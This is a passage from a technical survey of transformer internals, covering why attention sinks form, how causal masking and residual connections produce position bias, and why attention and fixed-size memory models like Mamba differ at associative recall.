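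This causes an error at the trigger. Because the content is random and continuous, the tokens with tiny values include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content coordinate. If each appears in a three-token sequence between the marker and the same trigger $t$, the correct outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by $(z-z')/2$. The marker's value is also close to zero, since the first position can attend only to the marker and has to output zero. Only $t$ can contribute much, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the value of $t$. Since there are at least two content coordinates, $z$ and $z'$ can be chosen so that their difference lies partly outside the direction of that value. The two outputs then can't both be right, which contradicts the assumption that the network makes almost no error.

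The argument holds with or without the exponential function, for any kind of attention in which the attention weights at each position add up to at least some positive constant and adding a token never raises the attention weight of another. Like the proof about one hidden unit, it covers all possible network weights, so Rabiza could count it as an explanation by constraint. But here a network can succeed at the task, and the constraint determines how it has to do so, which means the proof also identifies part of the mechanism in any successful single-layer network.

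Ran-Milo then trained networks on sequences of 16 tokens. A single softmax head put nearly all its attention on the marker at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU version did the task about as well while putting almost no attention on the marker. In a softmax network with four layers of four heads, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none, while the ReLU version had no sinks in any head.

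How far the theorems apply to language models depends on how well the models match the assumptions. The theorems cover networks with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or residual connections. They don't rule out one component cancelling another's unwanted output in a full transformer. Even for the networks they cover, the result for several layers guarantees a sink at only one layer and one position, whereas sinks in Llama 3 8B are nearly universal. The task also requires an output of almost exactly zero, but a little noise in a head's output may be acceptable in a language model.

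### Heads that switch off in language models

Some heads in real models behave much as the task requires. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker has the smallest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

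This head retrieves a single token instead of averaging many. Ran-Milo expects the proof to carry over to such cases almost unchanged, but leaves that extension to future research.

Other heads are active or dormant depending on the type of text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, where nearly all its attention goes to the first token.

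Guo and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They generated sequences of characters in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions were three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, each of which was followed by a copy of the character before it. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the attention head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start marker, which had the smallest value vector, everywhere else. Replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink here too.

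### Removing the normalisation

Replacing softmax with ReLU changes the function that turns scores into weights and also removes the requirement that the weights add up to one. To separate these two changes, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models (about 60 million parameters) in which a sigmoid function turned each score into a number between 0 and 1. One version used these numbers directly as weights, and another divided them by their sum.

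In a sigmoid attention model with normalised weights, 30 per cent of heads had a sink, compared with 0.4 per cent in a sigmoid model without normalisation and 18 per cent in an ordinary softmax model. All three predicted text about equally well. This is a very clean ablation because the two sigmoid models differ only in normalisation. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 per cent but made predictions slightly worse. One reservation is that Gu and colleagues had to rescale the unnormalised weights before counting sinks, because those weights are not shares of a total.

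Gu and colleagues also kept softmax and gave each head an extra learned key whose value was always zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 per cent of heads, and no head still had a sink on the first token. They then made the extra key's value large instead of zero. With the largest setting of one such vector, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent had a sink on the first token again. This fits the explanation well, since a head can't write nothing by attending to a key with a large value.

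### Adding a gate

If heads need sinks because softmax gives them no other way to switch off, another off switch should make sinks unnecessary, even with softmax in place. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. Their gate multiplies the output $Y$ of attention by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the vector $X$ at the current position:

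$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_\theta$ holds learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. The other gates they tried help to show why:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, a number for every dimension | 4.8% |
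| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% |
| On each head's output, the same for all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, before attention combines them | 29.7% |
| On each head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The gate that never falls below 0.5 has the same inputs and number of parameters as the most effective gate, but it can't close, and the sink is almost as strong with it as without any gate. It still provided nearly half of the most effective gate's improvement in predicting text, so a better model doesn't necessarily have weaker sinks.

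The other rows fit the same explanation. A gate that is the same for every input can't switch a head off only where the head has nothing to add. A gate shared across heads can't switch off one head while leaving another on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token a head attends to, so it can't block that token for one query and let it through for another. Extra parameters are an unlikely cause, because the gate with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters to a 15-billion-parameter model.

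Removing sinks may also help a model handle longer texts. Qiu and colleagues extended two models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their positional encodings, without further training. At the new length, the gated model scored 59 on RULER, a test of long-text abilities, and the ungated one scored 32. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relied on sinks that could not adapt to the new encodings. But the gate changes more than the sink, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect a model's ability to work at longer lengths.

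Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examine how the gate, which Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models already use, affects a network's outputs and training. If most positions attend to the first token, their outputs share a component from its value vector. This can create one dominant pattern across positions, which Kim and colleagues call a spike. The gate multiplies the outputs by numbers between 0 and 1, which can only shrink the spike, and they prove by how much.

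Any such gate would shrink other patterns too, so it matters whether it shrinks the ones due to sinks more. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that after they put all features on a common scale, patterns closely aligned with sinks kept 74 per cent of their strength and weakly aligned ones kept 94.5 per cent. Without the rescaling, the gate reduced both to under 5 per cent. Its effect was therefore selective in how the outputs varied across positions, but not in their overall size.

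Kim and colleagues derive a spike from a sink by assuming that the value vectors of all tokens are equally large on average. This assumption is doubtful because the first token's value vectors are unusually small in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and a sink with a tiny value would add little to the output. They did find that the dominant pattern often lined up with the sinks before the gate acted, but they measured this in a gated model, where there is less need for the first token's value to be small.

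The effect on training is easier to follow. Training adjusts the first token's value according to a gradient, which adds up contributions from every position that attends to it:

$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} a_{t1}\,\Gamma_t\,\delta_t$$

Here $a_{t1}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to the first token, $\delta_t$ is the gradient at that position's gated output, and $\Gamma_t$ applies the gate. With a strong sink, nearly every position contributes a lot to the sum, which can become very large. A gate value of 0.1 cuts a position's contribution to a tenth.

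Kim and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, with and without the gate. The gate lowered the share of attention on the first token from 8.4 to 1.3 per cent. The first token's gradient fell from 25 times the average for other tokens to less than 6 times, and the largest activations shrank from 320 to 67. In the ungated model, the high attention and the large gradients developed in the same middle and late layers. The equation takes the attention shares as given, so it explains how the gate weakens a sink's effects on training but not why a gated network attends so little to the first token. The comparison of different gates explains that better.

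### How much depends on training

Ran-Milo contrasts the necessity of sinks with the possibility that standard training steers networks towards sinks even when they could do equally well without them. Gu and colleagues also provide much of the evidence for this account. In their small models, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Fewer formed at a lower learning rate, and none formed when there was too little training data. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the proportion of heads with a sink from 15 per cent with no penalty to 41 per cent, while predictions got slightly worse. When weight decay was stronger still, it badly damaged the model and the sinks disappeared.

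Context length during training also affects whether sinks form. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks and those trained on longer texts had many more, although all the models reached similar losses.

All of these models used softmax, so softmax does not guarantee sinks. Necessity also can't explain the number of sinks, since in the weight-decay results a model with 41 per cent was no better than one with 15 per cent.

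Barbero and colleagues suggest why longer texts might encourage attention sinks. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the marker at the beginning of the prompt. They also expected larger models to have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the proportion of heads giving the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention rose from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 405 billion, though these models may differ in more than size. Over-mixing would explain why a network benefits when many heads do nothing, and softmax's normalisation explains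 why those heads need a sink.

Guo and colleagues found that training produces the sink through two changes that reinforce each other. When a head with nothing to add attends more to the first token, training shrinks that token's value vector. Attending to the token then does less harm, so attention to it rises again. They proved this for a simplified version of their copying task and saw a similar pattern in successive checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model.

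Training data also help determine which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved there. Barbero and colleagues trained models without a special marker at the start, and 65 per cent of heads still had a sink on whichever token came first.

The optimisation account therefore correctly explains when sinks appear, how many there are and where they form. But it can't explain why nearly all the sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed the normalisation and kept the training the same.

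### Does softmax explain the sink?

Of the four tests for an explanation from architecture, the requirement of an explicit contrast matters most here. Softmax can explain why a network has sinks when a similar network with unnormalised attention has none, but not why one softmax network has more sinks than another. Explaining why Llama 3.1 405B has more than the 8B model, for example, requires looking at size or training.

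The steps from motif to sink are unusually easy to trace, as the ten-token example shows. The retraining evidence is also strong, because the sigmoid models isolate the effect of normalisation, and the gated models show that softmax networks largely stop using sinks once their heads can switch off in another way. The main gap is scale, because Gu and colleagues removed normalisation only in models of up to a billion parameters, and the 15-billion-parameter gated model still used it.

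It is harder to confirm that large trained networks use sinks in the proposed way. The attention patterns and value vectors in Gemma 7B fit the account, but this evidence is observational. Barbero and colleagues intervened on small models that had been trained with the marker at the start of every text. Removing it reduced the proportion of heads with a sink from 91 per cent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. These networks depended on the marker, but they had never been trained on text without it, so the higher loss might not be due only to heads that could no longer switch off.

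A more precise intervention would replace only the marker's value vectors with typical ones from other tokens, leaving the marker and its keys in place. The attention patterns in that layer would stay the same, but previously dormant heads would start writing unwanted information. If the account is right, the apostrophe head should then harm the model's output mainly where there is no apostrophe.

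## Causal masking and the neglect of text in the middle

Language models have often used information in the middle of a long input less than information near its beginning or end. Liu and colleagues named this effect "lost in the middle" in 2023. They gave models a question and several documents, and varied the position of the document containing the answer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that accuracy reliably followed a U-shaped curve, and that GPT-3.5 and Claude did much worse when the answer was in the middle. Those models are several generations old, and the effect tends to be weaker in larger models, so these results are a poor guide to how badly 2026 models neglect the middle.

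A network has a position bias if it favours some positions over others regardless of their content. The architectural explanation of the U-shaped bias is that the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output and residual connections preserve the last token, while tokens in the middle have neither advantage.

### Four tokens and two layers

Suppose a network reads four tokens, and each position attends equally to itself and to every token before it. A single layer favours none of them, because the last position gives each token a quarter of its attention. In the second layer, however, the last position averages four vectors that are already mixtures:

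| Vector after the first layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Position 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average of the four | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The first token contributes to all four vectors, so its influence is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14)/4 \approx 0.52$. The last token contributes only a quarter of one vector, for an influence of $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \approx 0.06$.

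This calculation, called attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to each final position. The bottom row of the table is the last row of $M^2$, where $M$ is the matrix in the first four rows.

Now suppose each layer's output is half residual (the position's own vector) and half attention. Two such layers give

$$\left(\tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 M\right)^2 = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac12 M + \tfrac14 M^2$$

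where $I$ leaves every vector as it is. For the last position, the three terms add up as follows:

| Route through the two layers | Weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual both times | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention once | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention both times | 1/4 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Weighted total | | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

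The totals form a U even though the example has no learned weights, but the rise at the end covers only one token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, find the same pattern for longer texts in a closely related model. With uniform attention and not too much mixing, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the last. A document near the end of a prompt may be hundreds of tokens long, and in this model it would have no more influence than one in the middle. Some other mechanism must spread the advantage over more of the recent text.

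### The causal mask as a graph

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise the version without residual connections. They treat the mask as a graph, with an arrow from one token to another if the second can attend to the first. Information can travel through the network along any path with one step per layer. Under a causal mask, paths lead from the first token to every other token, but no path leads back to it.

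Each layer therefore shifts some influence to the first token, which never loses any. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. For a later token $j$, the share at depth $t$ is at most

$$C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. In the four-token example, the first token's share is 0.52 after two layers and 0.92 after five.

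The proof covers networks with one attention head per layer and no residual connections or MLPs. It also assumes that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, softmax always gives every permitted token some minimum attention, so no arrow in the graph disappears. Letting each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

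Positional encodings can work against the mask. One method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by $m$ times the distance between the two tokens. Within a single layer, attention to a token $x$ positions back then shrinks roughly as $e^{-mx}$. Over several layers, however, there are many paths to distant tokens, and Wu and colleagues show that the influence at depth $t$ is, up to constant factors,

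$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor grows with the number of paths. The expression peaks at about $x = t/(e^m-1)$, which for $m = 0.5$ is about 15 positions back at depth 10 and 37 at depth 24. Greater depth favours earlier tokens, and a stronger penalty favours recent ones. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, has a similar but weaker effect if the network relies mainly on the dimensions that rotate slowly.

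This expression has a single peak, so it doesn't produce a U shape. If the peak falls inside the text, the expression even favours the middle over both ends. The theory explains why depth and positional encodings have opposing effects, but not why models neglect the middle.

### How much each layer mixes

Herasimchyk and colleagues add residual connections to this theory. In their model, layer $t$ takes a share $\lambda_t$ of its output from attention and the rest from the residual connection:

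$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ describes how attention moves information between positions. The four-token example used $\lambda_t = \tfrac12$ in both layers.

They prove that each extra layer shifts the last position's influence towards earlier tokens, and that a smaller $\lambda_t$ or an encoding like ALiBi shifts it towards recent ones. The proofs assume that earlier positions direct their attention further towards the start than later positions do, which was very nearly true in the models they measured.

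These tendencies don't guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that satisfies the assumption but gives the tokens influences of about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. The last token attends almost entirely to the second, which attends almost entirely to itself.

For infinitely deep networks, they replace Wu and colleagues' inevitable collapse with a dichotomy, under similar assumptions about bounded weights. If the shares $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity, all influence collapses onto the first token. If they have a finite sum, every later token keeps some influence on its own position. The four-token example shows why the sum matters more than the number of layers:

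| Layers | Attention share per layer | Sum | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

So residual connections alone don't preserve the U-shaped profile. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the sum is finite too, and we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular model will have this profile. To determine that, we have to measure how much the model's layers mix.

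### The fit to trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues did this for ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated each layer's attention share from the sizes of its attention output and residual stream. They then compared the predicted profile with gradient influence, which is how strongly a tiny change to each token's embedding would affect the probability of the predicted next token.

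Each prediction's score was the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Over three collections of text, each cut into 256-token passages, predictions with measured shares had an average score of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a rollout without residual connections and 0.60 for one that took half of every layer's output from attention. At 2,048 tokens, the predictions with measured shares were still the closest for every model.

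It is less clear how much of this success comes from the architecture. Chowdhury called an earlier version of the argument partly circular because it takes the mixing shares from trained networks. The estimates don't use the measured influence, so the predictions could have failed, but the shares do depend on learned weights. For the five models with ALiBi, the rest of the prediction uses only the mask and the fixed distance penalties. For the five with RoPE, it also uses the trained model's attention patterns and value vectors.

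Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models. They predicted beforehand how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For BLOOM-7B1 with a multiplier of 0.8, the last tokens' share of influence rose by 2.3 percentage points, compared with a predicted 8.4. Changing one layer's output also changes what later layers attend to, which the predictions leave out.

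These experiments explain average influence, which is different from success at finding an answer. In ordinary text, the next word usually depends more on the previous sentence than on one a thousand words back, so a model that uses every position well could still have a strong bias towards recent text on average. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link with retrieval to future work. Hsieh and colleagues (2024), whose work Chowdhury summarises, provide some evidence for a link. Hsieh's team found a U-shaped attention bias that didn't depend on content, and subtracting it made models use the middle of the input better.

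### Position bias before training

Chowdhury removed the influence of training by measuring networks with random weights. Before training, the dot products of queries and keys are close to zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly, as in the four-token example. For a long text and $H$ layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through the text:

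$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

A value of 1 means an even share of influence. With one layer, the value is 1 everywhere, but with more layers, influence concentrates near the start. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

The prediction matched results from an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, gradient influence was highest at the beginning and end, and the peak was about 100 times the minimum. Removing RoPE hardly changed how positions ranked by influence (a correlation of 0.99), because rotating random vectors doesn't change how their dot products are distributed. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode positions differently, also had U-shaped influence profiles. So neither training nor RoPE is necessary for the U shape.

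Chowdhury goes further and calls the middle a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth. That is true of the formula above, which gives the exact middle of the text less than $10^{-25}$ of an even share at 24 layers. But if each layer takes a tenth of its output from attention and the rest from the residual connection, Chowdhury's formula for that case gives the middle about 46 per cent of an even share. Many paths then pass through attention only once or twice, and these spread influence much more evenly.

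Chowdhury also measured the pretrained version of Qwen2-0.5B on 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. The U remained, but training had deepened it about tenfold, making its peak about 1,000 times its lowest value. Training had also spread the rise at the end over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens, a broad advantage for recent text that uniform attention can't produce. When the input consisted of excerpts from different documents, new spikes appeared at the boundaries between excerpts.

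Chowdhury argues that the valley survives training because tokens in the middle also send back weaker training signals, so the network learns to use them more slowly. But an attention layer uses the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about finding a relevant token near the start could also help it find one in the middle. The training text is another possible explanation, since predicting ordinary text rewards attention to recent words. Finding a U-shaped curve both before and after training therefore doesn't show that the initial curve caused the later one.

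The causal mask by itself would shift influence toward early words with depth, but evidence from short texts also suggests that training can reverse part of this tendency. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found that in trained models the preference for recent words grew from layer to layer, while the preference for early words was weak and shrank. However, they measured individual layers, and a weak preference for early words in each layer could still add up over the whole network.

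### The same architecture on different tasks

Keeping the architecture fixed and changing the task shows more directly what training contributes. In *Lost in the Middle*, which shares its main title with the paper by Liu and colleagues, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, borrowed from research on human memory, the model had to recall the whole list in any order. In another, it had to recall only the last one to seven items.

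| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall the whole list | Near-perfect recall at every position, usually starting from the first item |
| Recall the last few items | Better recall of items nearer the end |
| Both tasks together | U-shaped accuracy in GPT-2; near-perfect recall in Llama |

GPT-2 has the same causal mask and residual connections in all three rows, but it neglected the middle only when it was trained on both tasks together. The architecture therefore doesn't force a model to lose information in the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything after the combined training, though it tended to start from either end of the list. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models had to continue a fragment of a list of symbols. When the fragments were drawn evenly from all parts of the list, accuracy was high throughout. When these were mixed with fragments mostly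 from the end, accuracy formed a clear U-shaped curve in GPT-2 and a slight one in Llama.

The architecture still affected how the models solved the tasks. Every position mattered equally in whole-list recall, yet GPT-2 and Llama tended to begin with the first item. A recurrent network, which reads a list in order without a causal attention mask, did the same and also recalled early items best. T5, a transformer whose encoder can attend in both directions, was about equally likely to begin at any position. This suggests that the preference for early items comes from processing text in one direction, whether through a causal mask or recurrence. However, T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask, so the comparison is not a clean architectural ablation.

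Salvatore and colleagues also disabled attention layers with strong attention sinks. This removed the preference for early items and impaired recall of the whole list, but had no significant effect on recalling the last few items. Because they disabled whole layers, the result doesn't separate the effect of losing the sinks from the effect of losing everything else those layers did.

Wu and colleagues used much smaller networks and reached a similar conclusion about data. Each input contained eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched one of them, and the network had to give the matching item's label. When the match was equally likely to be at any position, networks with a causal mask favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A U-shaped bias appeared only when the match was always at the first or last position during training, and only in networks with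 a positional encoding. Without a positional encoding, a causal network learned to favour the first position but not the last, even though the match appeared equally often at both in its training data.

### A default that training can change

The causal mask and residual connections give an untrained network a U-shaped influence profile. The experiments with word lists show that training can still produce accurate recall across the whole input, at least in small models on simple tasks, but that some mixtures of tasks can make recall from the middle worse.

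It is harder to say how much the default contributes to the failures of large models trained on ordinary text, because their training data may also reward attention to the beginning and end, which would produce the same curve. Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed specifically at the middle could remove the valley in a large pretrained model.

Measuring gradient influence in the GPT-2 networks that learned to recall whole lists would be a good way to test the connection between influence and retrieval, because these networks recalled items in the middle almost perfectly. If their gradient influence is still U-shaped, a U-shaped profile isn't enough to make a model recall middle items poorly. If it is flat, training can remove the architectural bias itself as well as its effect on accuracy.

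## Recall from the context in attention and in fixed-size memory

After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the next token should be 3, because 3 followed C earlier in the sequence. Researchers call this task associative recall. Every sequence has new pairs, so a network can't memorise the answers in training and has to find them in the context. Papers on the task call the letters keys and the digits values, but attention also has vectors called keys and values. To avoid confusion, we call them letters and digits here, and call the final C the question.

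Transformers usually recall information from the context well, and state-space models often do worse. This is partly because attention can go back to any earlier token once the question arrives, while a fixed-size memory contains only what the model stored beforehand. But this usual explanation accounts for less of the difference than it seems to, because much depends on a small component that either kind of network can have and on how researchers train the networks.

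### Induction in two attention layers

Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs do this kind of recall with a pair of heads, one in each layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how the pair works. On the example, it goes as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at 3 now contains both "3" and "preceded by C".
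2. In the second layer, the question C produces a query that matches keys for "preceded by C". Only the 3 has such a key, so the head attends to it.
3. The head copies "3" to the position of the question, which raises the score of 3 as the next token.

The head in the second layer is called an induction head. It works for pairs that never occurred in training, because it matches whatever token came before.

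Olsson and colleagues tested the role of induction heads by removing them from trained models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing the heads eliminated nearly all of this advantage. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how the first layer contributes to the output. They removed its direct contribution but left the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. The first layer therefore matters for what it passes to the second, as expected from the steps above.

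The steps don't determine how soon a network will learn them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a modified transformer on a minimal task and finds that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

In a single attention layer, each key comes from the token's own embedding and position, so the key at 3 contains no information about C. The question can match the earlier C, but the value vector there contains only "C", and the digit is one position later. Attending at a fixed distance doesn't help either, because the distance from the question to the answer varies.

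This rules out induction in one layer, but another method might still work. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a more general limit. Suppose Alice has the digits, each 0 or 1, and Bob has the letters. Bob wants to know the digit after one particular letter, and only Alice can send a message. A head's output at the question is a weighted average over all tokens, and in one layer the digits' part of that average doesn't depend on which letters precede them. Alice can therefore send one average vector and one total weight per head, and Bob can combine them with his half to compute the network's answer.

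If the network always answers correctly, Bob can use this message to recover any of Alice's $k$ digits, so it must contain at least $k$ bits. For a network with $h$ heads, $m$ numbers per vector and $p$ bits per number, reading $n$ tokens, this gives

$$hmp \geq \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

where $C$ is a constant. A one-layer network therefore has to grow in proportion to its input. A two-layer network can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

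At ordinary lengths this limit is easy to meet. For 257 tokens, Alice's message needs only 128 bits, and a single head with 64 numbers of 16 bits each provides more than that. So the proof doesn't explain why one-layer models of moderate size fail on short sequences. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) widened a single attention layer to as many as 2,048 numbers per token, but its accuracy did not improve on a version of the task with several questions per sequence.

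Olsson and colleagues argued that two layers matter only because the key has to depend on both a token and the one before it. They tested this by building that dependence into the key. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose the share is 0.1, and the question's query scores 10 against an unmixed key for C and 0 against any other unmixed key. The key at 3 is now nine-tenths the key for C, so it scores 9. Each C scores 1 and the remaining tokens score 0. Softmax then gives the 3 more than 99 per cent of the attention in a single layer.

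With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models, which may also have other mechanisms. For small models, however, the experiment shows that in-context learning depends on a link between each token and its neighbour, and that adding a second layer is only one way to provide it.

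Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same with a different component, a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of a few tokens before it. Adding one to a single attention layer raised its accuracy from 2 to 99 per cent. Applying the convolution to the keys alone was enough, as Olsson's account predicts, but so was applying it to the values alone. The second result is harder to explain because, if the convolution mixes in only preceding tokens, the value at the earlier C would cover the tokens up to C but not the 3 after it.

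### What a fixed-size memory has to store

The sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" doesn't indicate which letter will be queried, so a state-space model has to hold all four pairs in its state before the question arrives. A transformer can select among its stored keys and values after the question arrives.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a proof about copying. They consider any model with a finite set of states $S$, a rule for updating the state and a rule for producing output from it. The model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, and then has to repeat it. What it outputs depends only on its state at the end of the string, so each state leads to one copy. The model can get at most $|S|$ of the $D^L$ possible strings right:

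$$\text{error} \geq 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, and there are 17,576 strings of three letters, so the model can copy at most 6 per cent of them. The same reasoning applies to recall. If the letters are always A, C, F and D, and each digit ranges from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible sets of digits. A model that answers every question correctly needs a different state for each set, which takes at least 14 bits.

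The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computing time, so neither can make up for a state that is too small. Transformers also need memory in proportion to the length of the text, but their memory grows with each token they process. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies text by a longer form of induction. It finds the previous occurrence of the last $n$ tokens and outputs the token that followed. This method can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens repeats. For 1,000 random letters and $n = 8$, the chance of a repeat is less than 5 in a million.

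How much memory does Mamba need for recall? Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, calculate this for a simplified layer whose state is a table of numbers. One side of the table is proportional to the embedding size $D$ and the other is the state size $N$. To recall $N_f$ pairs from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with high probability, the layer needs

$$ND \propto N_f \log V$$

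and no layer can do with less, apart from a constant factor. Twice as many pairs require twice as much memory, but the vocabulary has to be squared to have the same effect.

These limits are real but often too high to explain experimental results. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In one of their comparisons, Mamba and transformer models with about 160 million parameters learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Such a string takes about 1,400 bits, or 45 of those numbers, and Mamba's state is far larger. Lack of memory therefore can't explain why the transformers needed only a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-memory model.

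Jelassi and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models could look up numbers in a phone book included in the prompt. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text. This shows that the difference matters outside toy tasks. But Pythia and Mamba differ in many components, so the test doesn't show which one causes the difference.

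### Which part of Mamba links a letter to its digit?

Each Mamba layer has a short convolution, usually four tokens wide, in front of its recurrent memory. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested what each part contributes. They trained small models of seven architectures on sequences like the example, but with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Each sequence had one question. They trained every architecture at several sizes and learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights.

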